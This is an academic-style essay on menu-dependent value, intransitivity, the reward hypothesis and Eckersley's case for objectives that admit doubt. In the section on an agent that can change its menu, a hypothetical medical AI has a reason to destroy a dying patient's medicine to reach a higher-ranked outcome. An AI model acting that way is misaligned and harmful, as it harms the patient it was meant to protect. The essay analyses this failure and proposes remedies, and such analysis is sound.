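Dancy (2005), in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, argues that this confuses the idea that inequality is harmless when it comes about by adding people with the idea that it is harmless when the alternative is of a certain kind. The two coincide here only because A is both the starting point and the alternative. If an outcome's history matters rather than its alternatives, its value can be the same whatever the alternatives are, and the case gives no reason to reject transitivity. Weber (2007), in *Is equality essentially comparative?*, rejects the comparative view of equality altogether, and therefore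 this argument against transitivity.

### Transitive on every menu

Handfield argues that even if Temkin is right about the three verdicts, they don't show that "better than" is intransitive. If the verdict on two outcomes depends on the menu, then "better than" is a relation between two outcomes and a menu. The natural way to state transitivity is to hold the menu fixed. For any menu q, if x is better than y given q, and y is better than z given q, then x is better than z given q. The verdicts in the paradox come from three different menus with two options each, so they cannot violate this rule.

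They do conflict with a stronger principle, which Handfield calls super-transitivity. Under this principle, if x is better than y and y is better than z on one menu, then x is better than z on every menu. Suppose B is best, A+ second and A last when all three populations are available. This ranking is transitive, but with super-transitivity it implies that B is better than A even when those are the only two options, and Temkin thinks A is better in that case.

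The same trouble arises for any ranking of all three populations without ties or gaps, because the pairwise verdicts form a cycle and the ranking must reverse at least one of those verdicts. If A is best of the three, it ranks above A+, which ranks above A when only those two are available. If B is best, it ranks above A, which ranks above B when only those two are available. Handfield knows of no passage in which Temkin says how the populations compare when all three are available, and takes the likely reversal as a warning not to mix verdicts from different sets of options.

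If the ranking depends on the menu, someone who finds that apples are better than bananas, and bananas better than carrots, can no longer infer that apples will be better than carrots on a different menu. Temkin thinks that practical reasoning depends on such inferences. Handfield thinks that Temkin overrates them, and that transitivity within a menu matters more because it guarantees that at least one option is no worse than any other. That is a good answer for someone who already knows the ranking on every menu. It is less reassuring for the designer of a learning system, because the system sees verdicts on some menus during training and then has to act on others, so it relies on the inferences that Handfield's answer gives up.

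The philosopher John Cusbert also thinks that goodness can depend on a set of outcomes and remain transitive, but he argues that it then needs a new rule connecting it to choice. The usual rule is to choose the best outcome. If goodness is relative to a set, the chooser must also know which set to use. When A, A+ and B are all available, one option is best in the ranking of all three, but the pairwise rankings form a cycle.

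### Cycles that have nothing to do with the menu

Attaching menus to verdicts does not remove every cycle. Handfield invents a relation, "more ertnog than", that depends only on the height and mass of the two things compared. If their heights differ by two inches or more, the taller is more ertnog. Otherwise, the heavier is. Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity*, gives these measurements:

| | A | B | C |
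|---|---|---|---|
| Height (inches) | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Mass (pounds) | 5 | 4 | 3 |

A is more ertnog than B, and B is more ertnog than C, because the objects in each pair are close in height and so are compared by mass. But C is two inches taller than A, so C is more ertnog than A. These pairwise comparisons stay the same whatever other options are available, so when all three objects are available, each is less ertnog than one of the others.

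Muñoz uses examples like this to correct Temkin's account of where transitivity comes from. The Internal Aspects View guarantees transitivity if an outcome's value is a single number, but the value could instead be a list of numbers, one for each way of being good. Suppose that three philosophers' work has these scores:

| | Dina | Ellie | Fumi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Elegance | 0 | 2 | 1 |
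| Funniness | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the better of two works is the one that wins on most dimensions. Then Dina beats Ellie on depth and funniness, Ellie beats Fumi on depth and elegance, and Fumi beats Dina on elegance and funniness. These comparisons form a cycle even though no score changes between them. Adding up the scores instead would remove the cycle, with totals of 11, 7 and 3.

Muñoz does not recommend majority rule for values, because it ignores how large each win is. Under that rule, Fumi beats Dina even though Dina's work is far deeper. A more plausible rule works like the one for height and mass. If the average quality of life in two populations differs by at least 99 points, the one with the higher average is better. Otherwise, the one with the higher total is better. Suppose the first of 100 populations has 10^11 people with a quality of life of 100, and each later population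 has ten times as many people as the one before, with a quality of life one point lower. Then each population is better than the one before it, but the first is better than the last.

Even the Narrow Person-Affecting View, one of Temkin's main examples of comparative value, can have this form. Take three worlds with two people each:

- World A has Alan at 10 and Chico at 5.
- World B has Alan at 5 and Betty at 20.
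- World C has Betty at 5 and Chico at 20.

If a comparison of two worlds counts only the people who exist in both, A beats B because of Alan, B beats C because of Betty, and C beats A because of Chico. Muñoz gives each world a list with one entry per person, leaving a blank for the missing person, and compares two worlds only on the entries filled in for both.

Muñoz suspects that there is a real difference between fixed lists of scores and values that shift with the comparison, even when both give the same verdicts. World B is good for Betty whether or not she exists in the alternative, so her score should be part of B's value in every comparison. Some philosophers would disagree, since the verdicts match.

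Anyone who has to write down an objective more urgently needs to know how people judge the options when all three are available at once. If people keep all three pairwise verdicts, no set of numbers will fit them, even if the numbers can vary with the options on offer. If they drop one verdict and settle on a ranking, that ranking depends on the options on offer, and numbers that vary with those options can represent it.

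Another possibility is to keep "better than" transitive but leave some pairs unranked. Handfield prefers this to giving up transitivity, partly because many philosophers already accept that some values are incommensurable. It also requires a less drastic change in how agents choose. An agent with gaps in its ranking needs only an extra rule for the unranked pairs, such as keeping what it already has, whereas an agent whose preferences form a cycle must sometimes choose against them.

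### A number for each outcome on each menu

If there are finitely many options and the ranking on every menu is complete and transitive, one utility function can represent all the rankings by taking the menu as a second input. The designer specifies u(A, {A, B}), u(A, {A, A+}) and so on, instead of a single u(A).

The trouble is that there are so many menus. Ten options make 45 pairs but 1,013 menus with at least two options (2^10 − 1 − 10). Each option appears on 511 of those menus, so the function needs 5,110 numbers instead of ten. Twenty options make 190 pairs and more than a million menus.

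Annotators who compare two responses at a time see only menus of two. With ten responses, that leaves 968 of the 1,013 menus of two or more unobserved. This hardly matters if value doesn't depend on the menu, because the pairwise comparisons then determine how the responses rank in every larger menu. But if value does depend on the menu, the pairwise comparisons don't determine those rankings without a further assumption. In the mere addition paradox, for example, the three pairwise verdicts are compatible with any of the six possible rankings of the full menu.

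A direct test for menu effects is to change a third option and see whether the ranking of the other two changes. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) runs this test on language models acting as judges. For each prompt, the judge ranks responses A, B and C, and separately ranks A, B and D. If A ranks above B in one ranking and below it in the other, the researchers count a reversal. They present A and B in the same order both times, because judges can also favour a response for its position.

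Models that allow for such effects already exist. *DeepHalo* (2026) describes a neural network in which the other options can change an option's utility. When its input is only which options are present, without their features, the network can approximate any choice function that depends on the menu. But it can learn these effects only from data that show them, and comparisons of pairs would not.

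Pairwise comparisons can leave out important information even when nobody's values depend on the menu. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) uses data on sushi preferences to choose the best short menu for a group of diners. A standard model includes two kinds of tuna. A model that also learns which tastes go together replaces one of them with sea urchin, because people who like one kind of tuna tend to like the other, so the second adds little. The same kind of model chooses eel and fatty tuna when it is fitted to pairwise comparisons alone.

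### Putting the menu into the outcome

A designer may not need a separate number for every menu if finer descriptions of the outcomes can do the work, as they did for Erna, the polite dinner guest. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, applies this method to a choice between three groups of patients:

- one young person with a terminal illness
- 10,000 people with a considerable impairment
- several billion people with a very slight impairment

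On the principle that Voorhoeve examines, each person has a claim to help, which is stronger if they have more to gain or are worse off to begin with. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it. One should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength. In a choice between two groups, one should treat the 10,000 rather than save the dying person, and treat the billions rather than the 10,000. But when the dying person can be saved, the billions' very slight impairments are too small to count. One should therefore save the dying person rather than the billions, and treat the 10,000 if all three options are available.

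The three pairwise choices form a cycle, but it disappears if "treating the billions" counts as two outcomes, one in which their claims are relevant and one in which they are not. The ranking, from best to worst, is then:

1. treating the billions when their claims are relevant
2. treating the 10,000
3. saving the dying person
4. treating the billions when their claims are irrelevant

Four numbers give the right choice on all four menus. A utility function with the menu as an input would need nine, and the difference grows quickly with the number of options. If each of ten outcomes has a relevant and an irrelevant version, 20 numbers replace 5,110. But the system also needs a rule for working out from the menu which claims are relevant.

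Temkin objects that this approach makes transitivity inapplicable rather than preserving it, since the relation no longer holds between the original outcomes. Voorhoeve replies that transitivity still applies to the new outcomes. It implies that treating the billions when their claims are relevant is better than treating them when their claims are irrelevant. That comparison is unusual, because the two outcomes can never be options in the same choice, but Voorhoeve sees nothing incoherent in it.

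### An agent that can change its menu

These comparisons become important once an agent can affect which options it will have. Suppose a medical system uses the ranking above and could treat any one of the three groups. It should treat the 10,000. But suppose it could first destroy the only dose of the dying patient's medicine. Only the 10,000 and the billions would then be left to treat, the billions' claims would become relevant, and the system could reach the outcome at the top of its ranking. It would have a reason to destroy the medicine, although the principle was supposed to protect people like this patient.

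Changing a menu for this sort of reason can also be harmless. If Erna had an orange in her bag, she could put it in the fruit bowl and take the last apple without being rude. Her reason has the same form as the medical system's, but destroying the medicine only removes the chance to help the patient.

One remedy is to hold the menu fixed from the start of a plan. "Destroy the medicine, then treat the billions" then shares a menu with saving the patient, so the billions' claims stay irrelevant throughout the plan. The system has to remember what it could have done earlier, and it can if its utility function covers whole histories instead of final outcomes. The designer still has to say when a plan starts. If a system let the medicine expire last week with today's choice in mind, its plan should not count as starting today.

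Another remedy is not to compare outcomes across menus. Handfield's notation fits this approach, since it ranks outcomes only within a menu. The system would then have no reason to destroy the medicine, but it would also have no reason to protect it or to look for a second dose so that it could treat two groups. Much useful work consists of creating better options, and an agent needs some comparison between menus to have a reason to do it.

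### Does redescription make transitivity empty?

If designers may split outcomes whenever they like, they can make any preferences transitive. John Broome raised this objection in 1991 with the example of Maurice, which *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) retells. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. The cycle disappears if staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice count as different outcomes.

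This method seems fair to Maurice, but Filipović also applies it to an investor called Herb, who only wants a good return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen. He also prefers Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" count as different outcomes, Herb's preferences are transitive too. The same method would make anyone's preferences transitive, so requiring transitivity would rule nothing out.

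Utility functions that take the menu as an input have the same weakness. For any behaviour, we can construct one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent chooses from each menu and 0 to everything else on it, so saying that an agent maximizes such a function rules nothing out. The function also gives no guidance on a menu whose options the designer has not yet assigned values.

Broome replies that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice can justify a preference in a way that the mere presence of Volkswagen on the list cannot. Filipović finds the line hard to draw. Suppose Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly counts, it is not obvious why Herb's hatred should not. Someone would have to decide which feelings can justify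 a preference, because the rules of consistent preference do not determine that.

The philosopher James Dreier looks for a way to test whether preferences are intransitive without judging people's reasons. Transitivity requires Maurice to prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, but he can imagine it, and if he would rather go mountaineering, his preferences really are intransitive. Filipović points out that Herb could pass the same test. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, adds that a reasonable person could fail it. Mauricette has the same cycle of preferences as Maurice, but she loves skiing, and for her the special comparison is between home and Rome, because going to Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She would still choose the mountains over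 home in Dreier's imaginary choice, so she would fail his test.

Mamou thinks that decision theory should assume a description that includes everything relevant to the agent, and leave the question of what makes a description good to a separate theory. But Herb cares a great deal about which shares are on the list, so his description would include the list. Filipović concludes that any rule based on the agent's own interests will be too permissive, while any stricter rule needs a theory of which interests are legitimate. The article itself suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is required in some kinds of decision but not in others.

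The need for value judgments is a serious problem for a theory meant to define rationality for every agent, whatever it cares about. It is a smaller problem for a designer, who has to make value judgments to write any objective. A designer can sensibly follow Broome's principle and split an outcome only when they can name a feature that matters and say how to recognize it on a new menu. "Cowardly" and "the last piece of fruit" meet this test, but "next to Volkswagen" and "at the top of the screen" don't. Including screen position might still improve the fit to annotators' choices, because *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the way a screen displays options influences what people prefer.

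The mere addition paradox shows that Broome's principle can allow more than one acceptable description of the options. A designer who follows Temkin's view of equality could treat A+ as two different outcomes, depending on whether the worse-off people could have been better off. A designer who thinks it regrettable to leave out worthwhile lives that would make nobody else worse off could instead treat A as two outcomes, depending on whether such lives were possible. Both features seem to matter, and both descriptions fit all three pairwise verdicts.

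| Feature | Ranking, best to worst | Best when all three are available |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable inequality | A+ with unavoidable inequality, A, B, A+ with avoidable inequality | A |
| Worthwhile lives left out at no cost | A with none left out, B, A+, A with some left out | B |

When all three populations are available, the inequality in A+ is avoidable, because B is possible. So in the top row, A+ drops to the bottom of the ranking and A is best. In the other ranking, A drops to the bottom because it leaves out lives that A+ would add without making anyone worse off, and B is best. A designer could not learn from pairwise comparisons alone which description to use. The designer would have to ask about all three populations at once, or find an argument about which feature matters more.

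## The reward hypothesis: which values a reward can express

In the examples so far, each number has applied to a whole outcome, such as a life or a population. In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent usually receives a number, the reward, after every step and learns to make the total as high as possible. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that whatever people mean by "goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. If he is right, either a reward can express comparative values or such values are not really goals.

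Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list the reward hypothesis among the dogmas that have shaped the field. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to be true of it, without affirming or refuting the hypothesis itself.

### Goals as preferences over histories

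Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between histories. A history is a finite sequence of steps, each consisting of what the agent observes and what it then does. Since the results of actions can be uncertain, the preferences also cover lotteries over histories. The goal doesn't depend on the environment, which only limits the histories the agent can bring about. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, is at least as good as another if the histories it produces are at least as good from some point onwards. The preferences can also belong to a designer, in which case the histories consist of what the designer observes.

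If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function u on histories. We can turn u into a reward by giving the agent, after each step, the resulting change in the utility of the history so far. If the empty history has utility 0, the rewards along any history add up to its utility.

But this reward can depend on everything that has happened since the start, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Standard algorithms use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom to guarantee a Markov reward.

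### The fifth axiom and the theorem

Let t be a single step, and let t·h be the history that begins with t and continues with h. Each step has a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, which sets how much the future matters after that step. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that putting t in front of each of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t), so the step can shrink or remove the difference but cannot reverse it.

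Preferences don't come with numerical differences, so the axiom uses gambles instead. For any A and B, the agent must be indifferent between these two:

- a chance 1/(1 + γ(t)) of t·A, and otherwise B
- a chance 1/(1 + γ(t)) of t·B, and otherwise A

When γ(t) is 1, both gambles are coin tosses. Suppose t is an hour's wait, A is a concert and B is an evening at home. One coin toss leads to either the concert after a wait or an evening at home straight away. The other leads to either an evening at home after a wait or the concert straight away. Each offers an even chance of the concert and an even chance of the wait, so the agent must not mind which evening the wait delays.

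According to the Markov Reward Theorem, preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if the expected value of some utility function u represents them, where u is 0 for the empty history and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The value of a history is therefore the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. For example, suppose three steps have rewards of 2, 5 and 4, each with a discount of 0.5. The last step alone has a value of 4, the last two have a value of 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and all three have a value of 2 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5. If every discount is 1, the value is the sum of the rewards. If a step has a discount of 0, later rewards add nothing to the value, which is one way to end an episode.

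The proof is short. The first four axioms provide u, and subtracting a constant sets the empty history to 0. Define r(t) as the utility of t on its own. Now apply the fifth axiom, with h as A and the empty history as B. The two gambles must have equal expected utility, and multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

which is the recursion. In the other direction, the recursion implies that u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) whatever h is. It is therefore the same for any two histories, and rearranging that equation gives the fifth axiom. The other four axioms hold because expected utility represents the preferences.

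### Values that depend on the past

Some ordinary goals fail only the fifth axiom. Suppose a parent hands out two treats, one after the other, and wants Ana and Ben to get one each. The record of each step shows only who gets that treat. Under a Markov reward, the first step cannot reverse a preference about the second. If Ana gets the first treat, the parent wants Ben to get the second, which requires u(Ben) > u(Ana). If Ben gets the first, the parent wants Ana to get the second, which requires u(Ana) > u(Ben), so no Markov reward can satisfy both preferences.

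*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a 2021 result about a designer who divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For some divisions, no Markov reward gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. One such division accepts only policies that take different actions in two situations. Bowling and colleagues show that preferring these policies violates their fifth axiom.

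The parent's values are not comparative in Temkin's sense. The parent's ranking of the histories is complete and transitive, with the two fair ones tied at the top. A reward can represent this ranking if each step also records who has already had a treat, so that "Ben gets a treat after Ana" and "Ben gets a second treat" count as different steps.

This remedy also works for one interpretation of the mere addition paradox. Dancy suggested that inequality may be harmless when it results from adding people, whatever the alternatives are. A utility function over histories can express that value, because the history shows how the inequality arose. Temkin's own view is harder to express this way, because it makes the value of A+ depend on what else was possible, which the history need not include.

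### Other ways of adding up a history

In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) add one of three conditions to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The conditions get stricter down the table, and the resulting utility functions get simpler.

| Condition | What it requires | Utility of a history |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The past never changes which of two futures is better | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
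| Additivity | Changing the past in the same way in two gambles never changes which is better, even if that past belongs to only one branch of each | The sum of the rewards |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the starting and final states matter | The final state's score minus the starting state's |

Path-obliviousness suits chess, where only the result counts, but not gymnastics. Memorylessness is almost the same as temporal γ-indifference, except that memorylessness allows the multiplier m(t) to be greater than 1 but not to be 0.

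When values are memoryless but not additive, two better parts can make a worse whole, which cannot happen with a plain sum of rewards. Suppose a year in an exhausting job is worth 2 but damages the worker's health so badly that everything afterwards counts for only a tenth as much. A year in an easy job is worth 1 and does no damage. After either job, the worker can travel, which is worth 10, or stay at home, which is worth 5. The exhausting job is the better year taken alone, and travelling is better than staying at home. But the exhausting job followed by travel is worth 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, while the easy job followed by staying at home is worth 1 + 5 = 6.

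Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, goes further and lets both tastes and attitudes to risk depend on the past. Someone used to luxury may get less from an ordinary meal, and someone who has just lost money may become more cautious. Haskell replaces the expectation with a more general function that reduces the uncertain future to a single level of utility, and replaces the sum with one that combines that level with current consumption. Both functions can depend on the whole history.

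An agent that had to remember its whole history would soon run out of memory, so Haskell merges histories whose differences no longer matter. Two histories merge if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and the same is true after any further step they share. This gives the smallest memory that still allows a step-by-step calculation. For example, after the first treat, the parent needs to remember only who got it.

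Haskell's theory is much more flexible about time and risk, but its first axiom still requires a complete and transitive ranking. The ranking covers pairs of a past and a plan, so the person must be able to compare the same plan after a traumatic past and after a happy one. No actual choice requires this comparison, because nobody chooses between plans that start from different pasts.

Weakening the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms leaves the same requirement in place. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops continuity but keeps completeness, transitivity and independence. Dropping continuity lets a designer treat a catastrophe as infinitely bad. The reward becomes a list of numbers, and the agent compares the expected totals in order, looking at the next number only if all the earlier ones tie. A plan with a 0.9 per cent risk of catastrophe then beats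 one with a 1 per cent risk, however much else the riskier plan would achieve.

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, study when a best policy exists, whether or not a reward can express the goal. For problems with a fixed number of steps and finitely many actions and observations, they prove that one exists if the preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy a weak form of independence. Under this form, mixing the same lottery into two options can turn a preference between them into a tie but cannot reverse it. An agent can therefore have a well-defined task without a reward, but the proof relies on ranking the actions at every step to pick the best one.

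### Sorting values by the axiom they break

The table sorts six values by the condition they fail.

| Value | What it breaks | A change that would accommodate it |
|---|---|---|
| The cycle of judgments about pain | Transitivity | Compare options in pairs, without scores |
| The pyramids or the giant panda | Completeness | Allow gaps in the ranking |
| Erna's politeness about the last apple | Nothing yet, because it is not a single ranking | Put the menu into the outcome |
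| As many deliveries as possible within an average fuel limit | Independence | Keep the limit separate from the reward |
| Safety before everything else | Continuity | Use a list of rewards in order of priority |
| One treat for each child | Temporal γ-indifference | Record the earlier treat |

The fuel limit fails for a less obvious reason than the others. Suppose a courier may use at most 10 litres on average. Plan A makes 5 deliveries with 10 litres, and plan B makes 8 deliveries with 14. B exceeds the limit, so A is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the courier carries out the plan or stays at home. A then averages 2.5 deliveries and 5 litres, and B averages 4 deliveries and 7 litres. Both are within the limit, so B is better. Independence rules out this reversal, and Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that goals with such limits can violate it.

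Longer histories don't break the cycle of judgments about pain, because the options in it are already whole lives. Bowling and colleagues remark that "no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences", but they give no argument for this, and their theorem can't be used as one because it assumes transitivity. They also answer the objection that people often choose irrationally by distinguishing stating a goal from behaving in a way that achieves it. This is a fair answer to evidence about lapses in behaviour, but Temkin's cycle consists of judgments about which life is better, and a designer would use those judgments to state the goal.

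Completeness fails in a different way. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana from having no preference at all, as may happen with virtues such as justice and mercy. A reward can't express this difference, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The paper notes that the economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962.

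*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) illustrates incomplete preferences with a voter who knows nothing about two candidates. More information could give the voter a preference, but a person torn between the pyramids and the panda may already know all the relevant facts. Hibbard also argues that an agent needs complete and transitive preferences to choose actions. This is too strong, because with finitely many options and no cycles, there is at least one option that no other beats, and an agent can choose it even if its preferences are incomplete.

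The axioms apply to a single relation between lotteries, so menu-dependent value does not break any of them. Erna's ranking of "apple" and "nothing" depends on the menu, so we have to decide what counts as an outcome before we can test her preferences against the axioms.

Treating histories as outcomes automatically distinguishes some choices by what else was available. If Erna looks at the bowl before she acts, taking an apple from beside an orange and taking the last apple are different histories. Even a Markov reward can differ between them, since the latest step includes what she saw. But this helps only if the history shows which options were available. Suppose two histories both lead to population A+ and contain the same observations and actions, although B was possible in only one of them. A utility function over histories must give them the same value, but on Temkin's view their values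 can differ.

The same restriction applies to policies. Bowling and colleagues discuss two policies that behave identically except in a situation that neither ever reaches. Since both produce the same histories, their framework must treat the policies as equally good. A designer who cares what the agent would have done in that situation would have to test the agent there, so that its behavior becomes part of a history.

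Once histories record the menu, completeness requires a ranking of histories with different menus. Such a ranking can give an agent a reason to change its own menu, as with the medical system that could destroy a dose of medicine.

### Describing behaviour is not enough

In another sense, a reward can fit any behaviour. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy is optimal for some reward function. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a simple construction for a policy that always takes the same action in a given state: the agent gets a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other. If the behaviour depends on the past, a reward that depends on the whole history can work in the same way. Any fixed behaviour therefore maximizes some reward, including going endlessly round the cycle of pains.

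Such a reward identifies the intended behaviour but may get the ranking of all other behaviour wrong. Suppose a delivery robot's ideal route takes four steps. On one run, it makes a harmless detour, taking two steps the ideal policy would not have taken, and still delivers the parcel. On another, it follows the ideal route for three steps and then drives into a canal.

| Run | Steps that match the ideal policy | Total reward | Designer's ranking |
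|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal route | 4 of 4 | 4 | Best |
| Detour | 2 of 4 | 0 | Second |
| Canal | 3 of 4 | 2 | Worst |

The reward ranks the canal above the detour. This matters because training often falls short of the ideal policy, and the agent's behaviour then depends on how the reward ranks imperfect runs. The designer also had to know the ideal policy before writing the reward. Bowling and colleagues similarly object that defining goals by behaviour leaves an intelligent agent with little to work out.

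Abel and Ho compare a reward to an expression in a language and take its meaning to be the preference it represents. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies the same way. In these terms, the robot's reward and the designer's judgments agree about the best policy but differ in meaning.

The mismatch is worse for cyclic judgments. Suppose an agent can repeatedly swap one life for another, and a designer gives it 1 point whenever it swaps to a life that the evaluator considers better. This reward matches all of the evaluator's pairwise judgments, but it also ranks histories by how many of these swaps they contain, and the evaluator never judged that swapping more often is better. For example, 300 swaps around the cycle earn 300 points, while staying with the mosquito bites earns none.

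## Eckersley's proposal: objectives that admit doubt

A reward function ranks every pair of outcomes, including pairs that its designers could not rank themselves. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have such an objective. His examples include systems that allocate doctors' time, estimate how dangerous a criminal defendant is, or control weapons. He proposes giving these systems an objective that can leave two outcomes unranked, or assign a probability of, say, 70 per cent to one being better.

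Eckersley's argument starts from population ethics, where the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain sets of plausible conditions.

### A cycle of four populations

The simplest theorem that Eckersley takes from Arrhenius is a stronger relative of the mere addition paradox. It has four conditions:

- Quality: there is at least one population, with everyone at the same very high level of welfare, that is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely worth living.
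- Dominance Addition: making everyone in a population better off, and also adding people whose lives are worth living, does not make things worse.
- Inequality Aversion: take any high, middle and low levels of welfare, and any number of people at the high level. If enough other people are at the low level, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at the middle level.
- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.

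Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* (2016) gives a short proof with four populations. In the version below, a life at level 100 is excellent, and lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living.

| Population | People and welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 |
| X | 1,000 at 101 and 1,000,000 at 1 | 1,101,000 |
| Y | 1,001,000 at 2 | 2,002,000 |
| Z | 1,001,000 at 3 | 3,003,000 |

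Let W be a population of the kind the Quality condition describes. X is W with every life improved and a million worthwhile lives added (or however many Inequality Aversion needs), so by Dominance Addition it is no worse than W. Y is at least as good as X by Inequality Aversion, and Z is better than Y by Egalitarian Dominance. But W is at least as good as Z by the Quality condition, which completes the cycle.

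The step from W to X is harder to reject than the matching step in the mere addition paradox, because it also benefits everyone who already exists.

### Why not settle the matter?

Eckersley considers five responses to results like this and recommends the last, which is to build uncertainty into the objective.

Another response is that present systems make decisions too small for such puzzles to matter. Eckersley replies that the same conflicts between objectives already affect bureaucracies and the software that advises them. The population theorem does not establish this on its own, because it assumes that populations of any size are possible. If no available population had more than 30,000 people, a system could add up welfare. W would score 100,000 and no population at level 3 or below could score more than 90,000, so the contradiction would never arise. The impossibility theorems about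 fairness that Eckersley mentions support him better, since they concern decisions of ordinary size.

Eckersley argues that learning the objective from people would not avoid the problem, because a network that outputs a single score ranks everything at every stage of its training, and because its supervisors' choices between pairs will contain the same conflicts, as they did in the three-pain example.

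Another response is to trade the objectives off with a formula. Eckersley doubts that a fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare makes sense. If the average counts for as much as the total when there are 8 billion people, it would count for only a hundredth as much as the total when there are 800 billion. More elaborate schemes, such as an imaginary parliament in which ethical theories vote, face a version of the same problem.

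The remaining option is to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a conclusion into a powerful system while experts are so uncertain and there is no political agreement.

### Leaving pairs unranked

A designer can build uncertainty into an objective by leaving some pairs unranked. Eckersley proves that avoiding a cycle requires leaving at least two of its pairs unranked. Suppose the designer ranks X above W, Y above X and Z above Y, and leaves only W and Z unranked. Transitivity still ranks Z above W, which contradicts the Quality condition. The same happens in a cycle of any length, because the remaining rankings form a chain from one member of the unranked pair to the other.

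Two unranked links are enough, because removing them splits the cycle into two separate chains. But every option in one chain must then be unranked against every option in the other. If any two were ranked, transitivity would rank one of the removed pairs in the reverse of its original order. A cycle of 20 options has 190 pairs. The split leaves 19 of them unranked if one option forms a chain by itself, and 100 if each chain has ten options.

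A designer might leave W unranked against the other three populations. The system would then never rank the vast population Z above the happy population W. It would also satisfy Dominance Addition, which requires only that X is not worse than W. But it would fail the Quality condition, which requires W to be at least as good as Z.

Eckersley says that a gap of this kind "uncertainly" satisfies a condition, which somewhat overstates what the gap achieves. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, had already proved a similar theorem, with five conditions, that assumes transitivity but not completeness. His conditions therefore cannot all be satisfied even if gaps are allowed. Gaps do let a system fall short of a condition without acting on the opposite view, which is an advantage when lives are at stake.

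A designer who wants gaps in the right places has to find out where people have them, and the usual data do not show this. Eckersley notes that when people say they cannot choose, existing systems treat the answer either as no information or as a near-tie. Many annotators cannot give that answer at all. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model someone who has to choose between options she finds incomparable as weighing two considerations, with weights that vary from one occasion to the next.

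Suppose x is 3 points better than y on one consideration and 2 points worse on the other. She picks x whenever the first consideration gets more than 40 per cent of the weight. If its weight averages 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points, she picks x about 84 per cent of the time. A Bradley–Terry model would represent this as a moderate preference for x plus noise, although she has no settled preference. If x were better on both considerations, she would pick it every time.

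*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) cites Eckersley in arguing that using a utility function assumes that preferences have no such gaps, and it points to experiments in which people's preferences are incomplete. A complete list of someone's comparisons could record the gaps, but it would be enormous and would give little guidance about new options. The paper suggests more compact alternatives, such as giving each option a range of utilities or a separate score for each value.

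### Spreading the doubt

Eckersley's other version keeps every ranking complete but gives the system a probability distribution over rankings. He proves that if n verdicts form a cycle, the system must give at least one of them a probability of 1/n or more of being wrong.

Every complete and transitive ranking violates at least one of the n verdicts, so the average number of violations, weighted by the probability of each ranking, is at least 1. This average equals the sum of the n verdicts' separate chances of being violated, so at least one verdict's chance must be 1/n or more.

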